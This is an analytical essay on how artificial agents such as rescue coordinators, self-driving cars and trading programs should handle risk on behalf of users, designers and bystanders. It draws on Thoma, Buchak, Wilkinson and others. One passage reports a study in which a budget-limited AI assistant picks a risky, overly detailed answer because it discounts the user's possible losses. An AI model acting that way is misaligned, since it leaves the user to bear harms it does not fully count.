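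| Function r | Weighted deaths if the car stays | Weighted deaths if it changes lanes | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (risk neutral) | 0.0030 | 0.0020 | Changes lanes |
| p² | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | Changes lanes |
| p¹⁰⁰ | 0.2595 | 0.1904 | Changes lanes |
| p⁴⁸² | 0.7650 | 0.7652 | Stays |
| 1 − √(1 − p) | 0.0548 | 0.0632 | Stays |

The function in the last row assigns a weight of √q to a bad result with small probability q. Tripling q multiplies the weight by only 1.73, so the car stays in its lane. This function also reproduces Thoma's other verdicts. It values the gamble in Accident 2 at 0.88 lives, less than the one life that can be saved for certain. Over 100,000 lane cases it favours changing lanes, with about 214 weighted deaths compared with 312 for staying. But it treats very small risks strangely. A one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a thousand, so a person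 who valued every dollar equally would pay up to $1,000 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million.

In the seminar on the chapter, Thoma remarks that a person who looked only at the worst possible result would stay, but that it might be enough to give the worst results extra weight. Extra weight is enough with the square-root function but not with Buchak's usual example. The rescue case is better evidence that reasonable people differ from a risk-neutral machine, because its verdict requires only ordinary caution about a coin toss, whereas the lane verdict requires a special fear of unlikely disasters.

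An expected-utility maximiser would stay only if two deaths were more than three times as bad as one, since 0.003 × u(1 death) must be a smaller loss than 0.001 × u(2 deaths). For a person with constant absolute risk aversion, this means a risk tolerance below 1.44 lives. Such a person would also choose to stay in all 100,000 cases, and on average a hundred more people would die as a result.

### The case for following the user

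Many writers on machine ethics adopt the low-level view without arguing for it. They ask what one car should do in one crash and apply the answer to every car. MIT's Moral Machine website, for instance, collected people's answers to such dilemmas from 2016 to 2020. Thoma (2021) points out in *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* that none of its scenarios involved uncertainty. If researchers added probabilities to the scenarios, people's answers would probably not be perfectly risk neutral, and a designer who followed those answers would have to build in some caution.

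Thoma thinks the most promising argument for this view appeals to liberal neutrality, the principle that governments, and perhaps large technology companies, should not impose one answer where reasonable people disagree. One way to respect this principle is to leave some moral decisions to individuals. Several authors have proposed adjustable ethics settings that would let a car's owner bring its programming closer to her own moral views. If reasonable people also disagree about risk, the car should have an adjustable risk setting as well. Those who propose ethics settings have usually overlooked this, and often assume risk neutrality.

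Supporters of adjustable settings often say that a compulsory setting would be paternalistic. Thoma objects that this argument is circular, because overriding an owner's choice is paternalistic only if the choice was hers to make, which is the question at issue. The lane case also endangers three people outside the car and nobody in it, and stopping someone from endangering others is not normally paternalism. The appeal to liberal neutrality likewise seems weaker here than Thoma suggests, because leaving a decision to individuals is easiest to defend when they bear the consequences themselves.

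Users are also closer to the harm. They decide to switch the machine on, and they may see the accident and have to live with the memory. Thoma thinks this will make them feel responsible, and that feeling responsible for a choice they didn't control and wouldn't have made is a considerable burden. It is less clear whether they really are more responsible.

A reader of Thoma's 2021 article also pointed out that if it is acceptable for a human coordinator to go to either accident, asking what a human should do does not tell the designer where to send the team. Adjustable settings would solve this for users who state a preference, but the machine still needs a default for everyone else. Buchak has proposed using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, on the grounds that nobody can fault a person for being cautious on their behalf.

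Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, argue against that default. A client whose financial planner is too cautious loses a chance of higher returns and has good reason to complain. Treating that complaint as less serious than one about losses already assumes strong risk aversion. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that taking extra risk for somebody else is sometimes permissible, and is easiest to justify when those involved are vulnerable and have only bad options. Both objections seem right, because in the rescue centre case the cautious choice removes the only chance of survival for the three people at Accident 2.

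### Does acting for people mean copying their caution?

Even a machine that acts for a particular person might not have to share that person's attitude to risk. Thoma examines this possibility in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), using the example of a patient who must choose between two treatments. The first would certainly shorten her life by two years. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise would not shorten it at all, so the expected loss is 1.8 years. Suppose the patient would choose the first treatment, but somebody chooses the second for her and she loses nothing.

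Whether this person has let her down depends on why she is cautious. If she dislikes being exposed to risk in itself, she has lost something she cared about. If she is cautious only as a way of trying to keep as many years as possible, she got everything she wanted, and people who think we should defer to others in order to do what is good for them have no clear reason to defer to her caution. Some instrumental habits plainly don't deserve deference. Thoma imagines a shopper who always takes the left of two identical lettuces, and nobody would wrong this shopper by picking the one on the right.

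Buchak's theory, the best-known one that permits the user's caution, treats caution as a way of pursuing one's aims, so it gives a machine a rather weak reason to copy that caution. Respect for a person's autonomy could provide another reason, but Thoma notes that cautious people might be happy for someone bolder to act for them.

Others favour deference. Nicholas Makins argued in 2023 that medical decisions should reflect patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences among outcomes, according to Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients*. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a thesis on regulating technologies such as AI therapy, Zhou (2026) considers deference the only appropriate response when patients' attitudes are known. But a patient bears the risk of her own treatment. If the reason for deferring is that a person should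 have a say over the risks to her own life, then in the lane case it supports deferring to the pedestrian and the other car's passengers, not the owner of the self-driving car.

### The case for following the designer

The main reason for the high-level view is that cautious cars would kill about a hundred more people over 100,000 cases. Thoma adds that designers who built cars as proxies for cautious owners would have to ignore deaths they could predict. Regulators could never control human drivers so closely, because drivers have little time to think in an emergency and would not let the state direct every manoeuvre. Designers do have time to think, and they have to specify how the car will behave.

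Another difference between the two positions, according to the philosophers Karhu and Francis, is that programmers do not know whom their code will harm or benefit when they write it. This ignorance can justify a program even if someone who knew who those people were when the machine acted could not justify the same choice. The argument supports judging the design separately from the single emergency, but it does not by itself require the designer to maximise the total.

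Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin appeal to moral luck. Whether a car meets a stumbling pedestrian, and whether the pedestrian falls, is partly a matter of luck, so two owners may use identical cars in the same way and only one of the cars may kill somebody. Since it seems unfair to hold only that car's owner responsible, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would spread the responsibility across everyone who uses that type of car. Thoma points out that holding the manufacturer responsible would also avoid the unfairness, and that it would then be natural to describe the choice from the manufacturer's position.

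That last step is not very secure. Compulsory insurance already spreads the cost of accidents over many drivers without regulating how they drive. Insurance could do the same for cars with adjustable risk settings, so the argument from luck supports sharing the costs more clearly than it supports risk neutrality.

The high-level view also has drawbacks. Machines would make some choices that careful people would reject, and governments or technology companies would gain control over matters that individuals used to decide. Thoma does not choose between the two views and thinks the right answer may depend on context.

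### Why the split threatens shared responsibility

Many authors hold that designers, users and others share responsibility for what a machine does. Thoma argues that under risk the same program often can't be justified from everyone's position, which complicates sharing responsibility and creates a problem of fairness.

1. Anyone who will have to answer for a choice has some claim that the designer consider it from her position.
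2. The user's position and the designer's position can justify different programs.
3. The machine can follow only one of them, so at least one party will have to answer for a choice that made sense only from the other's position.

For example, if a company builds cautious cars to suit their owners, it seems unfair to blame the company for the extra deaths across the fleet. If it builds risk-neutral rescue machines, it seems unfair to blame a local user when the team saves nobody, since that user would have chosen to save one person for certain.

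Thoma argues that letting the parties negotiate does not help, because they would first have to agree on which decision they were negotiating about. This seems too strong. A user and a designer can bargain over the program's risk setting while each judges it from their own position, much as a buyer and a seller can agree on a price without agreeing on what the goods are worth. They might settle on a neutral default with a limited range of adjustment. But Thoma is right that a compromise would not make the program fully justifiable to both.

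Few authors have replied to the chapter directly. Clatterbuck and colleagues, who discuss Thoma's later work on choosing for others, come closest on this point by defending shared responsibility. They follow the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that machines usually act together with people. Nyholm compares this to a bank robbery in which a child holds the gun while an adult supervises. The adult is accountable, although the child does most of the work.

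On this view, responsibility depends on who supervises the machine and who can change its behaviour. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast a Tesla crash and a Google car crash, both from 2016, with some simplifying assumptions. If the Tesla's driver was told to supervise the car and could take over, it may make sense to hold the driver accountable. If the Google car's passenger had no such role, and Google monitored and updated the car, Google is at least partly responsible.

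This shows how several parties can be responsible for one accident, but it does not answer Thoma's complaint about fairness. A better answer might be that the parties are responsible for different acts, the designer for the policy and the user for deciding to use a machine that follows it. Thoma anticipates this in a footnote, replying that users may still reasonably refuse responsibility for a feature that makes sense only across many machines. That reply is persuasive about blame but less so about compensation, because legislators can decide who pays without deciding from whose position the choice was justified. German law, as Thoma notes, already makes individual users liable for damage that parking sensors cause.

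Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe what can happen when the person held responsible for a machine has too little control over it. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian at night. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that, according to US investigators, would probably have prevented the crash. The car alerted its test driver 0.2 seconds before the impact. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was that the driver was distracted by a phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that a company should not make a person answerable for a machine without giving her enough time and information to control it.

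### Why coordination does not remove the conflict

Users sometimes have good reasons to accept a rule imposed on everyone. Thoma cites work by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller suggesting that if owners could choose how selfish their cars should be, each might choose a selfish setting, although all of them would prefer everyone to choose an altruistic one. Rules about emissions and driving styles that prevent traffic jams have similar benefits. In such cases the two views recommend much the same design, because each user can see that a common rule is better for her.

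Thoma argues that the rescue and lane cases are different because they are independent. A common rule changes only what the machine does in each case, from what a cautious user would have chosen to what she would have refused. The possible results and their probabilities in each case stay the same, so the user has no reason to agree to the rule.

This is true if she cares only about the results of her own machine's choices. But in the seminar Thoma suggests that all the agents may share an interest in keeping the number of deaths low. If a cautious coordinator cares about the total number of people saved, the cases are no longer separate for her. Suppose two centres each face the rescue choice, and their coordinators apply r(p) = p² to the total.

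| | The other centre goes to Accident 1 | The other centre goes to Accident 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She goes to Accident 1 | 2 lives | 1.75 lives |
| She goes to Accident 2 | 1.75 lives | 1.875 lives |

She should play safe if the other centre does, but take the risk if the other centre takes it, because two independent risks partly offset each other. With a hundred centres, she should likewise play safe if all the others do, and go to Accident 2 if even one of them goes there. Everyone playing safe saves 100 people, while everyone taking the risk is worth about 141.5 lives to each of these cautious coordinators, so they would welcome a rule that sent every team to Accident 2.

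Zhao's argument about disease control agencies relies on the same preference for a common policy. Coordination can remove the conflict for people who care about the total saved, but not for those who mainly want to avoid personally saving nobody. Thoma's dilemma therefore depends partly on which of these concerns a good proxy should have.

### Users who face the same risk often

In another footnote, Thoma concedes that some low-level agents also face certain risky decisions very often and may then have reason to be risk neutral in each one. Thoma replies that the rescue and lane cases are rare and have high stakes for the individual, so only high-level agents face enough of them for the totals to matter.

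This is convincing for the lane case. Under the square-root function, staying remains the better policy until a driver expects roughly a hundred such encounters. A driver who stayed in all hundred would have about a 26% chance of killing at least one person, and ordinary drivers face far less danger than that.

It is less convincing for the rescue centre. Thoma counts a local authority that uses an artificial rescue coordinator as a low-level agent, but with r(p) = p², an authority that expected only three such choices would prefer a policy of always going to Accident 2. A hospital with a fleet of nursing robots would make many decisions about alarms within weeks, even if each nurse they replaced had made relatively few. Conversely, a company that builds a single machine for a rare emergency is a high-level agent with almost no repetitions to rely on. The number of independent choices an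 agent controls therefore matters more than whether the agent is a user or a designer.

Machines may also increase the number of choices ordinary users make. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that if AI agents let people make many more attempts at important choices, even cautious people might behave more like risk-neutral ones. A user whose trading program made thousands of small independent trades a year would have much the same reason as the company that sold it to set it to risk neutral.

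## When many repetitions do not justify risk neutrality: results since 2022

If the number of independent choices matters more than whether an agent is a user or a designer, a designer needs to know whether any number of choices is enough to justify risk neutrality and, if so, how many. *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (Wilkinson 2021) addresses both questions, for people whose caution comes from a curved utility function and for those whose caution comes from Buchak's function r.

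The law of large numbers guarantees that the average result of a long enough series almost certainly lies close to the expected value. This implies nothing directly about expected utility or REU, because a very cautious person may care a great deal about the small remaining chance of a bad total. The long-run argument therefore needs a separate proof for each theory.

### What repetition guarantees

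Wilkinson proves that if one option has a higher expected value than another and r is continuous, a long enough series of the first has a higher REU than an equally long series of the second. As the series grows, the chance of a seriously disappointing average shrinks towards zero, and so does its weight under r. If utility is proportional to the good at stake, the possible disappointment grows only in proportion to the number of repetitions, so its effect on the average disappears.

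Wilkinson states a similar theorem for expected utility. It covers every increasing utility function whose absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with wealth. That is too broad, as the following function shows:

u(v) = −exp(−v) − exp(−2v)

Its absolute risk aversion is (1 + 4exp(−v))/(1 + 2exp(−v)), which falls steadily from almost 2 at very low wealth to almost 1 at very high wealth. Now offer this person n even bets that win 2 or lose 1, starting from v = 0. These are Samuelson's bets in units of $100. The expected utility of the series is

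−1.427ⁿ − 3.704ⁿ

while refusing gives −2. Both powers grow with n, so the person refuses the series at every length, although each bet has an expected gain of 0.5. The proof treats the chance of a bad total as negligible once it is small enough, but under this function the pain of a bad total grows faster than its probability shrinks.

Samuelson's theorem already implies this result, because the person would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth, even though her risk aversion varies. Wilkinson is therefore wrong to say in a footnote that Samuelson assumed constant absolute risk aversion.

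Hellwig (1995), in *The assessment of large compounds of independent gambles*, gave a safer condition, showing that it is enough for absolute risk aversion to approach zero as wealth rises or falls without bound. In the example, it falls only to 1. According to Whelan, Ross himself noted that falling risk aversion does not satisfy his conditions for eventually accepting a series. So a person who maximises expected utility has to lose almost all of her caution at extreme levels of wealth before this argument is sure to apply to her.

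Unlike expected utility theory, Buchak's theory allows someone to accept many copies of a gamble that she would refuse singly at every level of wealth. Chew and Epstein (1988) had shown in *The Law of Large Numbers and the Attractiveness of Compound Gambles* that theories more general than expected utility can allow this. For example, a person with r(p) = p² and linear utility would refuse one of Samuelson's bets at any level of wealth but accept many of them.

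Even for REU, the theorem doesn't cover options with equal expected values. Wilkinson compares a certain benefit of 1 with an even chance of 2 or nothing. A person with a cautious r prefers the certain benefit however often the choice recurs, because her penalty for risk never quite reaches zero. This exception is fairly harmless because a risk-neutral chooser is indifferent between the two options. A designer can therefore let a machine break such ties cautiously without lowering the average benefit.

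### How many repetitions are enough

The other exceptions arise because the theorems describe what happens as n goes to infinity, while people make a finite number of choices. For any finite series, there is some r so cautious that an agent with that r would prefer the safe option throughout.

Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two charities for a $50 donation. One would spend it on eye surgery and certainly cure one person of blindness. The other would lobby governments to improve sanitation, with a 1% chance of bringing about 101 cures. The lobbying charity would cure 1.01 people on average, so its advantage μ is 0.01 cures per donation, with a standard deviation σ of about 10.

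Under the penalty formula, a person with r(p) = p² starts to prefer the lobbying charity after about 320,000 donations (σ²/(πμ²)). The threshold is only three cases for the original rescue and about 1,600 for the 34% version.

The preprint of Wilkinson's article gives a threshold of 11 donations for this r, which cannot be right. Eleven donations to the lobbying charity have only a 10.5% chance of achieving anything, and their REU is about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 certain cures from the surgery. Wilkinson also gives an REU of about 10,100 for 10,000 donations, but that is their expected value. Their REU is about 9,530, still less than the certain 10,000 from the surgery. For the more cautious r(p) = p⁴, the preprint gives a threshold of 55 donations, but the correct figure is about 1.07 million. These corrections support Wilkinson's conclusion, since they show that caution persists over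 many more donations than the preprint suggests.

The preprint's figures for expected utility are correct. Someone with the utility function √v starts to prefer the lobbying charity after about 2,540 donations, and someone with ln(v + 1) after about 5,060. The person with the logarithmic function becomes less risk-averse as cures accumulate, so her total penalty for risk levels off at about 50 cures. The lobbying charity's advantage of 0.01 cures per donation adds up to more than that after roughly 5,000 donations. With r(p) = p², the total penalty keeps growing in proportion to √n, so the threshold is more than 60 times higher.

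Nobody makes 320,000 such donations, since that would take about 15 a day for 60 years. A widely used program could make that many choices within days. The same attitude to risk can therefore justify caution in every human donor and risk-taking in the program, provided that the program's designer cares about the total.

Wilkinson argues that a defender of caution can adopt a more extreme r, and that the required attitudes are "not so extreme at all" given that people face long series of choices. This is plausible for short series but not for the hundred rescues. To prefer Accident 1 a hundred times, a coordinator with r(p) = pᵏ would need a k above 1,000. If she faced no other risks, she would then rather save one person for certain than take a 99% chance of saving 20,000.

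### High stakes and the last few choices

Real choices differ from one another. Thoma speculated that a long series of different gambles has the same effect as one gamble repeated many times, and Wilkinson offers a proof. If enough other risky decisions lie ahead, REU ranks the option with the higher expected value first, even in a choice the person faces only once. The spread of the later gambles' combined outcomes must keep growing as more gambles are added. Wilkinson's stated conditions don't quite ensure this, since a series of gambles that shrink quickly enough would also satisfy them. The corresponding theorem for expected utility fails for the same function as before.

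How many later decisions are enough depends on the stakes of the present one. Suppose a coordinator with r(p) = p² expects to take 10,000 later gambles, each with an even chance of saving two people or nobody. The risk at Accident 2 then adds less than 0.01 lives to her total penalty, so she sends the team there. If the accident were a thousand times larger, she could save 1,000 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 3,000. The gamble would add only about 778 lives to her REU, so she would choose the certain rescue. With enough additional background gambles she would take the risk, but in a still larger disaster she would again choose the certain rescue.

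Thoma suggested that a theory which agrees with risk neutrality about small gambles offers no real alternative to it. Wilkinson replies that agreement in thousands of minor cases matters little if two theories disagree about the most important ones. Wilkinson's historical examples include Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Katharine McCormick's decision to fund research on the contraceptive pill. Wilkinson's reply seems right, and it gives a designer a reason to make one machine treat routine dispatches and a national disaster differently.

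The last exception concerns people with few choices left, and it depends on replacing resolute choice with sophisticated choice. In Stefánsson's example, a sophisticated chooser reasons backward and refuses every bet, which leaves her with no risk at all. Wilkinson makes the safe option uncertain too, with a 90% chance of curing one person and a 10% chance of curing nobody. Future safe choices then provide background risk, and a sophisticated chooser with enough of them ahead takes the lobbying gamble today.

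However, the number of donations required is very large. With r(p) = p², a plan to always back the lobbying charity becomes better than always choosing this slightly uncertain surgery at about 2,500 donations. A sophisticated chooser needs roughly 735,000 donations still to come before she will choose lobbying once. With fewer left, she foresees that she will choose surgery every time, and those surgeries add too little uncertainty to make the large risk of lobbying acceptable to her. So sophisticated choice agrees with risk neutrality only very early in an extremely long series.

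Wilkinson notes that growing more cautious near the end of a series of choices matches the usual advice to move savings into safer investments before retirement. This caution suits a retiring investor better than a rescue machine, because the people at the last accident have as much at stake as the people at the first.

### Results that are not independent

All these thresholds assume that the results are independent. Copies of one program share their code, training data and often their sensors, so they may fail together.

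Let ρ be the correlation between any two results, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. The variance of the total is then nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) instead of nσ². If the total still has roughly a normal distribution, the penalty per case for r(p) = p² is

σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/(πn))

As n grows, this falls towards σ√(ρ/π) but never below it. The n correlated results reduce risk only as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.001, a billion cases reduce risk no more than a thousand independent ones would. If taking a risk would be justified only over more than 1/ρ independent cases, no number of these correlated repetitions will justify it.

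| Choice, for r(p) = p² | Independent cases needed | Correlation above which no number is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue with a 50% chance of saving three | 3 | 0.35 |
| Rescue with a 34% chance of saving three | About 1,600 | 0.0006 |
| Donation with a 1% chance of 101 cures | About 320,000 | 0.000003 |

Caution remains justified in the original rescue only if the machines' results are closely correlated. In the 34% version, a correlation so small that few engineers could measure it is enough to justify caution. Even half the critical correlation doubles the number of cases needed, from about 1,600 to about 3,200.

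The normal approximation can mislead when the common cause is a rare fault. Suppose there is a small chance s that a hidden error makes every attempt at Accident 2 fail, while the overall chance of success in each case remains 34%. As the number of cases grows, the REU per case with r(p) = p² approaches 1.02 × (1 − s). The cautious policy is then better only if s is above about 2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01 rather than 0.0006. With r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), which gives unlikely disasters much more weight, the limit is 1.02/(1 + √s), and a fault with a probability of 1 in 2,500 is enough to favour caution. Besides the correlation, a designer needs to know what might go wrong in every machine at once and how much people fear such an event. If the same fault could also spoil rescues at Accident 1, the outcome of the safe policy would no longer be certain either.

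A hypothetical fleet of self-driving cars illustrates the difference between scattered and shared errors. Suppose that over hundreds of millions of miles the cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and then several of them drive into the same closed stretch of road.

Both could be true of the same software. So many miles would be good evidence about scattered errors, because these average out. They would be weaker evidence about an error that every car would make in a situation the fleet has seldom met. One incident at one site would not be enough to estimate ρ. But several cars making the same mistake would suggest a common cause, and a regulator might reasonably suspend the whole fleet, even though nobody suspends all human drivers when one of them enters a closed road.

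### Gains that multiply

Lives saved in separate rescues add up, but returns on reinvested money multiply. If a coin toss raises a person's wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%, the expected change is +5%. Yet one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so somebody with equal numbers of wins and losses loses about 5% per toss. After 100 tosses, an initial $100 has an expected value of $13,150 but a median of 52 cents. The chance of finishing ahead is 14% after 100 tosses and about 0.01% after 1,000.

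The law of large numbers still applies, but to the logarithm of wealth, whose changes add up from toss to toss. Repetition here makes the gamble with the higher average almost certain to do worse, the opposite of its effect in the rescue case.

In 1956 John Kelly proposed that a long-run investor should stake whatever share of wealth maximises the expected logarithm, and so grow as fast as possible if wins and losses come up in their usual proportions. For this coin the Kelly share is 25%. Paul Samuelson objected in the 1970s that most people who maximise expected utility should not follow Kelly's rule. As Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, describe the dispute, Samuelson's point was that very rare sequences can have consequences large enough to determine the best choice. (The co-author is the economist Larry Samuelson.)

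Samuelson's objection is easy to see for a risk-neutral investor, who would stake everything on each toss because that gives an expected $13,150, compared with $346 under the Kelly rule. More than half of the $13,150 comes from sequences with at least 71 wins in 100 tosses, which together have a probability of about 1 in 62,000. A risk-neutral investor weights those sequences by their probability but doesn't discount them further for being unlikely.

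Eden and colleagues turn the objection into a general result. They consider investors with constant relative risk aversion η, whose utility is w^(1−η)/(1 − η), or ln w when η is 1. Let q be the proportions of good and bad periods that actually occur, r(a, q) the growth rate of wealth under policy a if those proportions occur, and I(q) the speed at which their probability shrinks as the horizon T grows, so that the probability is roughly exp(−I(q)T). The steady growth rate that the investor would find just as good as policy a is then approximately

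max over q of [r(a, q) − I(q)/(1 − η)] if η is below 1

min over q of [r(a, q) + I(q)/(η − 1)] if η is above 1

The logarithmic investor plans for the typical proportions of wins and losses. The bolder investor chooses as if wins were more likely than they are, and the more cautious one as if they were less likely. The table applies this to 100 tosses, starting with $100.

| Utility of wealth W | Best share to stake on each toss | Expected final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of finishing ahead | Share of wins the person in effect plans for |
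|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (risk neutral) | 100% | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% | 71% |
| √W | 50% | $1,181 | $100 | 46% | 56% |
| ln W (Kelly) | 25% | $346 | $186 | 69% | 50% |
| −1/W | 12.5% | $186 | $159 | 82% | 47% |

The best share for each η is the same for one toss, a hundred or a million, because each toss multiplies the expected value of W^(1−η) by the same factor (or, for η = 1, adds the same amount to the expected logarithm of W). The cautious investor in the last row therefore has no reason to move towards the risk-neutral investor's share in the first row just because the bet is repeated.

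Nor does repetition help a person with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally and must stake everything each time. Her REU is the expected value of the lower of two independent final amounts. The lower of two positive numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so

REU ≤ 100 × [½(√1.5 + √0.6)]²ⁿ ≈ 100 × 0.99934ⁿ

This is below $100 for every n, so she refuses the series whatever its length. If she instead won $50 or lost $40 on each toss, regardless of earlier results, she would accept any series of at least 26 tosses. Her choices differ, even though the odds and r are the same, because the stake in the first series grows and shrinks with her wealth.

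The long-run argument therefore applies poorly to a trading program that reinvests its profits, even if it makes thousands of independent trades a day. It applies better to a program that places small trades of fixed size and whose owner can cover the losses. Eden and colleagues suggest that their model also describes economic growth and the size of a population, where ruin means extinction.

Most people may be neither purely hopeful nor purely fearful about extreme results. Eden and colleagues therefore also examine an investor with utility w − 1/w, who is almost risk neutral when rich but dreads bankruptcy. In each period she divides her money between cash that loses 3% and a stock that gains 10% with 95% probability and otherwise loses 80%. A risk-neutral investor would put everything into the stock, which also grows in a typical run of periods. She holds only about 87% in it because of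 disastrous runs whose disutility grows faster than their probability shrinks as the horizon lengthens. Somebody who observed only her ordinary years would see no reason for her caution. She can do better by permanently splitting her starting money between a riskier fund and a safer one, which in the long run gives her the same growth-rate equivalent as the risk-neutral investor.

If booms and busts tend to persist, bad runs are more likely and a long period contains fewer effectively independent draws, even when the overall share of good years stays the same. Eden and colleagues find that this lowers welfare for anyone with η above 1, and that models which assume independent years may understate the long-run cost of recessions. Errors shared across machines similarly reduce the number of independent draws when outcomes add rather than multiply.

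Their results concern the limit of very long horizons. The researchers don't claim that a sensible person should care this much about extremely unlikely events, and they leave open whether it is rational to maximise expected utility over such horizons at all. Either answer creates difficulties for a designer who appeals to the long run. If rare sequences count in full, repetition doesn't make caution irrational. If they don't, the designer needs a reason for ignoring them, and would also lose the argument for staking everything on the coin.

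### Machines that can run out of resources

Ruin also matters when gains add up rather than compound, if running out of money ends the series. Suppose a person with $500 accepts Samuelson's bets one after another and cannot borrow. The chance that she ever loses everything is 0.618 to the fifth power, or about 9%. With $1,000 it is 0.8%, and with $100 it is 62%. Offering her more bets doesn't reduce this risk, because most of it comes at the start, before her winnings have built up. The calculations for a hundred bets assumed that she could always pay for the next one.

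*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies a machine whose designer tells it only to maximise the expected sum of rewards over a fixed number of rounds, which is a risk-neutral objective. Each reward adds to or subtracts from a budget, and the machine stops for good when the budget reaches zero.

The limit affects the machine's choices in two opposite ways. The machine can never lose more than its remaining budget, so it has an incentive to gamble when little is left. But it also loses every future reward if it stops, so it has an incentive to protect itself when many rounds remain. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a large enough budget makes the machine choose by expected reward alone. With a small budget, it tends to be cautious when many rounds remain and reckless near the end.

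Their example is an AI assistant whose user will leave if total satisfaction falls to zero. Satisfaction is now 10, and one round remains.

| Action | Possible changes in satisfaction | True expected change | Expected change as the machine counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | +1 | +1 |
| Give a moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | +7 | +8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | +4.5 | +9 |

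The machine gives the extreme answer because it counts the possible loss of 100 as a loss of 10. If satisfaction were above 50, it would give the moderate answer. A machine that is risk neutral about its own rewards can therefore be reckless with the user's, because she may have to bear the whole loss.

A heavier penalty for the worst outcome does not solve the problem, because the machine still expects to lose only 10 even if the loss rises from 100 to 1,000. The designer can instead raise the reward for a harmless outcome, here by making a request for more detail worth more than 9. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that this approach can rule out a bad outcome if the machine has two actions with no possible outcome in common. Otherwise, there may be no adjustment that works.

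The planning horizon is another source of conflict. A user may care about the next ten years while the machine plans for the next ten rounds, which leads the machine to take risks that would look foolish over the longer period. In one calculation, the machine stopped choosing the risky action only when its horizon increased from 100 rounds to 200.

These results are about an ideal planner that knows all the probabilities and has a single resource, so they don't predict how often present systems behave this way. They do show that a risk-neutral objective need not produce risk-neutral choices. If a trading program stops when its account is empty, its designer cannot rely on thousands of planned trades to average out, and has to decide who will cover the losses and what happens after a bad start.

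## What the people at risk could accept: answers from ethics

The owner of a trading program can promise to cover its losses, but nobody can compensate a stranger whom a machine has killed. When a machine endangers people who neither own nor use it, it seems natural to ask what those people could accept, as well as what the user or the designer would choose. This is hard to answer because the people at risk want different things, and those who lose don't share in what the others gain.

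Assume there is one victim at Accident 1 and three at Accident 2. The table gives each person's chance of dying in the rescue and lane cases. Playing safe means going to Accident 1 or staying in the lane, and taking the risk means going to Accident 2 or changing lanes.

| Person | Chance of dying if the machine plays safe | Chance of dying if it takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue: the victim at Accident 1 | 0% | 100% |
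| Rescue: each victim at Accident 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Rescue: somebody equally likely to be any of the four | 75% | 62.5% |
| Lane: the person at the roadside | 0.3% | 0% |
| Lane: each passenger in the other car | 0% | 0.1% |
| Lane: somebody equally likely to be any of the three | 0.1% | 0.067% |

### If nobody knows which victim they will be

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls proposed judging social arrangements by what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Rawls called this choosing behind a "veil of ignorance". Harsanyi added that people should assume they are equally likely to be anyone, so that each person's interests get the same weight.

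Behind such a veil, each of the four accident victims has a 1/4 chance of living if the team goes to Accident 1 and a 3/8 chance if it goes to Accident 2. Their attitudes to risk make no difference. Each of them will either live or die, so an option that gives them a chance p of living has a risk-weighted expected utility of

u(death) + r(p)[u(life) − u(death)]

This value rises with p for anyone whose r rises with p. A cautious person with r(p) = p² values the two chances at 0.06 and 0.14 of a life, and a risk-neutral person values them at 0.25 and 0.375, but both want the team to go to Accident 2. They also want this in the 34% version, where the chances are 25% and 25.5%. All three people in the lane case want the car to change lanes.

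In general, if N people have an equal chance of being in each position, each person's chance of living is the expected number of survivors divided by N. The argument therefore always supports the option that saves the most people on average. This is risk neutrality about lives, and it applies even to a machine that will make only one choice. Correlated results don't weaken the argument, because each person's chance would still be 3/8 if a single storm decided the outcome of a hundred rescues.

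The comment *Rawls' veil of ignorance supports maximizing expected value* applies the argument to 500 people in danger. One option gives each of them an 80% chance of surviving. The other has a 90% chance of saving everyone and a 10% chance of saving no one. Anyone who might be one of the 500 would choose the second. The comment adds that refusing the gamble would mainly spare the feelings of the person deciding. This objection is stronger for a proxy, which is not entitled to a risk attitude of its own.

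Considering only each person's chance of survival leaves out harm to communities. If the 500 people in the example are a whole village, their deaths would also destroy a community. A designer who worries about one fault killing thousands of people at once may have a similar concern. The designer could count the loss of a community as a further harm, but then the possible outcomes are no longer just life and death, and attitudes to risk matter again.

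Risk attitudes also matter when injuries differ in severity. Suppose a machine can either leave four people with injuries that halve the value of their remaining lives, or restore three to full health and let the fourth die. Behind the veil, the first option is worth 0.5 and the second r(0.75). The second option is therefore worth 0.75 to a risk-neutral person, 0.56 to someone with r(p) = p² and 0.42 to someone with r(p) = p³, so people with different attitudes no longer agree.

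The victim at Accident 1 might object that he knows where he is, and that what he would have chosen in ignorance does not bind him. This objection seems strong in a single emergency but is weaker against a policy, because a designer who writes the program years earlier doesn't know who will be at either accident.

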